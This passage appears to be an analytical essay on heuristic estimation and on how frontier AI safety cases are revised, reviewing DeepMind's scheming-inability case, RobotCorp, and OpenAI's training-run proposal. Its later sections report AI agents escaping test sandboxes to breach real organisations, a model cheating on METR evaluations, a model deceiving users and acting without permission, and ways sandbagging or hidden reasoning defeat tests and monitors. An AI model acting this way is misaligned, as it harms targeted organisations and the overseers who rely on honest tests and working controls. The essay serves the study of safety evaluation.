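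Their example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If x and x + 2 are prime independently of each other, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. But they are not quite independent. A prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lowers the estimate again, and the known relations together raise it by about 30%. Another correction allows for the fact that smaller numbers are more often prime. For N = 1,000,000 the estimate develops like this:

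| Considerations included | Estimated number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Independence only | 5,240 |
| Relations between x and x + 2 | 6,920 |
| Primes are denser among smaller numbers | 8,250 |
| Actual number | 8,169 |

Each new argument replaces the previous estimate without contradicting it, because that estimate was only the best guess from the relations known at the time.

A revision can also overturn a conclusion completely. The same reasoning about x and x + 1 predicts, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The conclusion was false despite its probability of 1, because that probability accounted only for chance and not for the risk that somebody had overlooked a connection between x and x + 1. The 39% for the car with the alarm has the same limitation. It is calculated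 on the assumption that safe cars raise the alarm 2% of the time, with no allowance for that assumption being wrong.

Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a heuristic estimator, that evaluates heuristic arguments as a proof checker evaluates proofs. A proof checker returns "proven", "disproven" or "don't know", and one valid proof settles the matter. A heuristic estimator would take any number of arguments, for and against, and always return a best guess. Conflicting arguments would change that guess, whereas conflicting premises in a classical proof make every statement provable (explosion).

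Christiano and colleagues test the idea on small logical circuits by estimating how often the output is 1 when the inputs are random. Formal verification would instead check whether the output can ever be 1. For one circuit with three inputs, treating all the parts as independent gives an estimate of 47%. The true figure is 25%, and the estimate is too high because two of the parts share an input. Pointing out the shared input should correct the estimate, but it is hard to define a program that accepts every such argument and no bad ones. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have. For example, its estimates should be consistent with proofs, and repeating an argument should not change them. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six.

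Correct arguments could mislead even a perfect estimator. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and nothing more is known, so the best estimate of their sum is 0. Someone then proves that A is 1, and the estimate rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. Over many honest arguments, these errors should tend to cancel out. But a developer who knows all three values can choose to prove only the favourable one, and the estimate will be too high even though every argument behind it is correct.

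## How have safety cases for frontier AI responded to contrary evidence?

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, usually write their own safety cases, so they choose which evidence to include. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed borrowing the method from aviation and nuclear power for both company rules and government regulation. By 2026, reviewers had a published case to examine, and several incidents had tested the kind of assumption these cases rely on.

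### What the cases claim

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the model cannot cause the harm. A control argument is that the model could cause the harm, but safeguards prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but will not try.

| Claim | What it assumes | Evidence against it |
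|---|---|---|
| The model cannot cause the harm | Tests bring out its full ability, and the harm requires the ability they measure | It does better with new tools, or the harm turns out to need less skill |
| Safeguards prevent the harm | They work against a model that tries to get round them, and they don't all fail together | A model escapes from a closed test environment |
| The model will not try | It behaves in use as it does in tests | It recognises tests and behaves differently in them |

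A model may do badly on a test because it is holding back (sandbagging) or because the testers left out tools and memory users will later give it. As models get better at recognising tests, reassuring results show less about what they can or will do. Control arguments have a similar weakness if the safeguards include a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, because the monitor may miss a plan the model leaves out.

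### How much confidence can a case survive losing?

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case template for cyber misuse. The top-level claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One subclaim is that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, and another is that it poses no risk of novel ones.

Barrett and colleagues calculated confidence for a safety case fragment with seven components, assuming that all seven are necessary and independent. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, a team needs about 99.3% confidence in each component. If new evidence lowers confidence in one component to 80%, confidence in the whole fragment drops to about 77%. Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be very hard to reach for judgements about future events.

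A developer can be more confident in a safety case if it makes a weaker claim. If a system enables one small attack, the claim "the system poses no cyber risk" is false, but "the probability of losses above a certain sum is at most 1%" could still be true. Weakening the claim is sensible as long as the executives who approve the system notice the change.

Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in challengers from outside the company whose explicit goal is to find defeaters, or flaws in the safety case. The developer then decides which defeaters to investigate first by considering how much each would reduce confidence, whether it breaks the logic of the case, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. Considering the amount of work makes sense for a busy team, but it could put a serious doubt that would take a year to settle at the bottom of the list.

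They also used language models in place of the experts who would normally estimate probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, though similar models may all make the same mistake.

### A published case under review

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case argues that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. It has two main premises:

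1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a three-month review by six people, each working about one day a week. Premise 1 of the safety case relies on a narrower claim, that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counterexamples to this claim and found failures that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

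DeepMind's case does not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which includes losses above $1 billion. The Knight Capital loss was smaller. Both that loss and the CrowdStrike outage were also accidents, while a scheming model might have to get past people who are looking for sabotage. Still, the outage is enough to refute the claim that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. Premise 1 therefore loses support, and so does the top-level claim, although the outage is not evidence that Gemini is dangerous.

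DeepMind could give up premise 1. It could also limit the claim about humans to deliberate harm, which would be reasonable but would leave harm from mistakes to another safety case.

The reviewers also wanted the case to specify what behaviour would make it invalid. Premise 2 depends on the model lacking certain abilities, but developers are trying to improve some of these abilities because a product that understands its situation is more useful. A later model will therefore probably provide evidence against premise 2. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is unclear what decision a failed premise would have affected.

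### An assumption that no evidence could refute

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse DeepMind's argument for a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp's safety case inherits both DeepMind's argument and the objections to it. Of the 18 defeaters listed in the case, 13 are open, four are unresolved, one is superseded and none has been refuted.

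The superseded entry is the assumption that a company's oversight works as well against an AI system as against human employees. The researchers withdrew it because it did not include a quantity, so no measurement could count against it. They had no measurement showing that it was false. They replaced it with the claim that code review catches at least a set share of the harmful changes a specified adversary would attempt, without too many false alarms. They kept the old assumption in the document, marked as withdrawn, so that later readers can see what changed.

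The new claim is an improvement because a test could show it to be false. But nobody has run that test yet or decided what the share should be. The table still rates the old objection as low in severity because the new claim is stricter. That rating seems premature without evidence that the company meets the stricter requirement.

Withdrawing the assumption also cancelled four objections on a separate list, all to the idea that human reviewers can outdo the agent. One was that the agent writes more code than reviewers can read. The new claim does not depend on reviewers outdoing the agent, but the agent will still write as much code, which could cause review to miss its target.

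RobotCorp's biggest retreat was from deciding whether to deploy the agent to deciding whether to fund more safety work. Theories of belief revision don't cover this kind of change, because they only deal with which beliefs to give up. A case with seventeen unsettled defeaters cannot justify deployment, but it can help a company decide what to investigate next.

### Do these cases start too late?

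Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise frontier AI safety cases from the standpoint of safety engineering. In industries such as aerospace, engineers develop a safety case alongside the system, from early development until the system goes out of use. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers reduced its hazards at every stage, and testing it against bird strikes is only one step. In their safety cases, frontier AI developers mostly argue, once the model is finished, that they have tested it and found nothing dangerous.

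If an engine fails a test, engineers can search its safety case for the design decision that the result calls into question. A team whose AI model fails can't do this if the safety case contains only tests of the finished model, because the team has no record of earlier decisions.

Feakins and colleagues also find a gap in the cyber template that Barrett and colleagues used in 2025. In the template, evidence directly supports the subclaim about novel attacks, with no argument to explain why that evidence is enough. More generally, Feakins and colleagues point out that people justify using safety cases for AI by the method's record in other industries. That record is no longer a reason to trust AI safety cases if they leave out the techniques behind it. This is a fair point, although nobody has yet shown that the full set of techniques would work for frontier AI. Engineers can usually trace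 an engine's behaviour to its parts, which is much harder with a large neural network.

In 2026, several of the most serious surprises came from tests, before the models involved had reached the public.

### OpenAI's agents leave an isolated test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. Three statements conflict:

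1. Agents in the test environment cannot reach outside systems.
2. These agents were running in the test environment.
3. These agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI accepted that its agents had done it, so statement 1 had to be withdrawn, but it was still unclear how much else to withdraw. The company could close the gap in this particular sandbox (a closed environment for running software) or, more broadly, give up the assumption that any sandbox can contain such capable models by itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, concludes from the incident that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone, and describes wider monitoring and training without live internet access.

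OpenAI could also have withdrawn a claim about the agents' abilities or their willingness to attack a real company. In their RobotCorp study, Barrett and colleagues argue that the stealth and situational awareness shown in this incident probably rule out inability arguments for the most capable models. Developers would then have to rely on safeguards or the model's good behaviour.

OpenAI's actions that summer don't show which premise it had revised, because it strengthened monitoring, alignment and containment together and gave two reasons for doing so. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company stopped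 running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

OpenAI's existing rules also might not have provided a written argument to revise. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies mainly to models released to outside users, and the company introduced safety cases for training only after the incident.

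OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access and gave up the premise that those tests covered the failures that mattered. It then built new tests from these failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring and restored limited access.

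### Anthropic's tests reach real organisations

Later that July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The breaches contradicted the belief that the evaluations would affect only test systems.

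If the environment was misconfigured, it differed from the one Anthropic had planned. This is like verifying one network and installing another in a car. Anthropic could then withdraw its assumption about the set-up and keep all its claims about the models.

Whether it should keep those claims depends on whether the models could tell that their targets were real. If a model had every reason to think that an organisation was simulated, its attack shows little about how it would treat a real one. If the model noticed signs that the target was real and carried on, the breach is also evidence against the claim that it will not try to cause harm. Investigators would need the records of each run to tell which happened.

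Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks. These measures do not by themselves show whether Anthropic revised any claim about its models. Halting evaluations also makes safety cases harder to support, because evaluations provide much of the evidence about what a model can do.

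### What does a pass show if the model cheated?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model had cheated.

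Cheating is an undercutting defeater for a pass, because the model may not have been able to do the task honestly. METR could respond in several ways:

- It could count the attempt as a failure. This may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly.
- It could count the attempt as a success, which may overstate the model's ability at the intended task.
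- It could discard the attempt, but the remaining tasks may then be unusually easy or hard.

METR did not consider its figures robust, so in effect it withdrew them as reliable estimates. It had also said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the highest figure would be doubtful even if the model had never cheated.

Suppose a developer argues in an inability case that GPT-5.6 Sol usually fails at tasks that take a skilled person a 40-hour week. The lowest estimate supports this claim, but the highest contradicts it. The developer could quote whichever figure suits its case without reporting a false number. An honest developer would report the whole range and treat the claim as unsupported until better tests narrow it. The cheating also bears on the separate question of whether the model does what people intend when a shortcut is available.

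### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to match the rigor of aviation safety cases because new capabilities bring new complexity.

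*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. The proposal therefore starts earlier than the cases that Feakins and colleagues criticise, but it still separates one stage of a model's lifecycle from the rest.

The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes several rules for challenging a case and stopping a run:

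- Another team member writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case. Any one of them can stop the run.
- If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, the company activates a plan to pause all affected runs.
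- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically.
- After a serious incident, researchers investigate the cause with controlled experiments, and the company publishes its findings.

Under the rule about new problems, a doubt can take effect before it is resolved, as in Assurance 2.0. OpenAI had already adopted a similar rule for its monitoring by August. According to Help Net Security, teams must pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is a false alarm.

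Stopping a training run does not repair its safety case. Neither 卜 nor The Indian Express describes what a revised case would have to show before training could resume. The published findings could provide part of this information if they identified the failed premise and its replacement, as the RobotCorp document does.

The dissent report also comes from inside the company, whereas Barrett and colleagues want outside challengers. The proposal would give auditors enough access to check the case, which may help. But time is a problem, because the outside review of DeepMind's case took three months, and OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

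OpenAI cancelled that release the same week it published the proposal. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the new version had deceived users more than its predecessor in tests and had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI still hoped to train future models from the same base model. It could instead have given up the base model too, or released the new version with tighter restrictions. Mowshowitz was unsure whether the proposed safety cases would be enough, but thought they would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out.

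OpenAI says that by November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. It relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and controls in the surrounding system after deployment. These safeguards may not fail independently, because a model that hides its intentions could defeat two of them at once by appearing well aligned in tests and evading the monitor.

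OpenAI has since suggested that competing developers adopt common rules. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, developers would have to show that their safeguards work before their models exceed agreed capability limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't specify the limit or what counts as passing, so no test result can yet show that a developer has failed.
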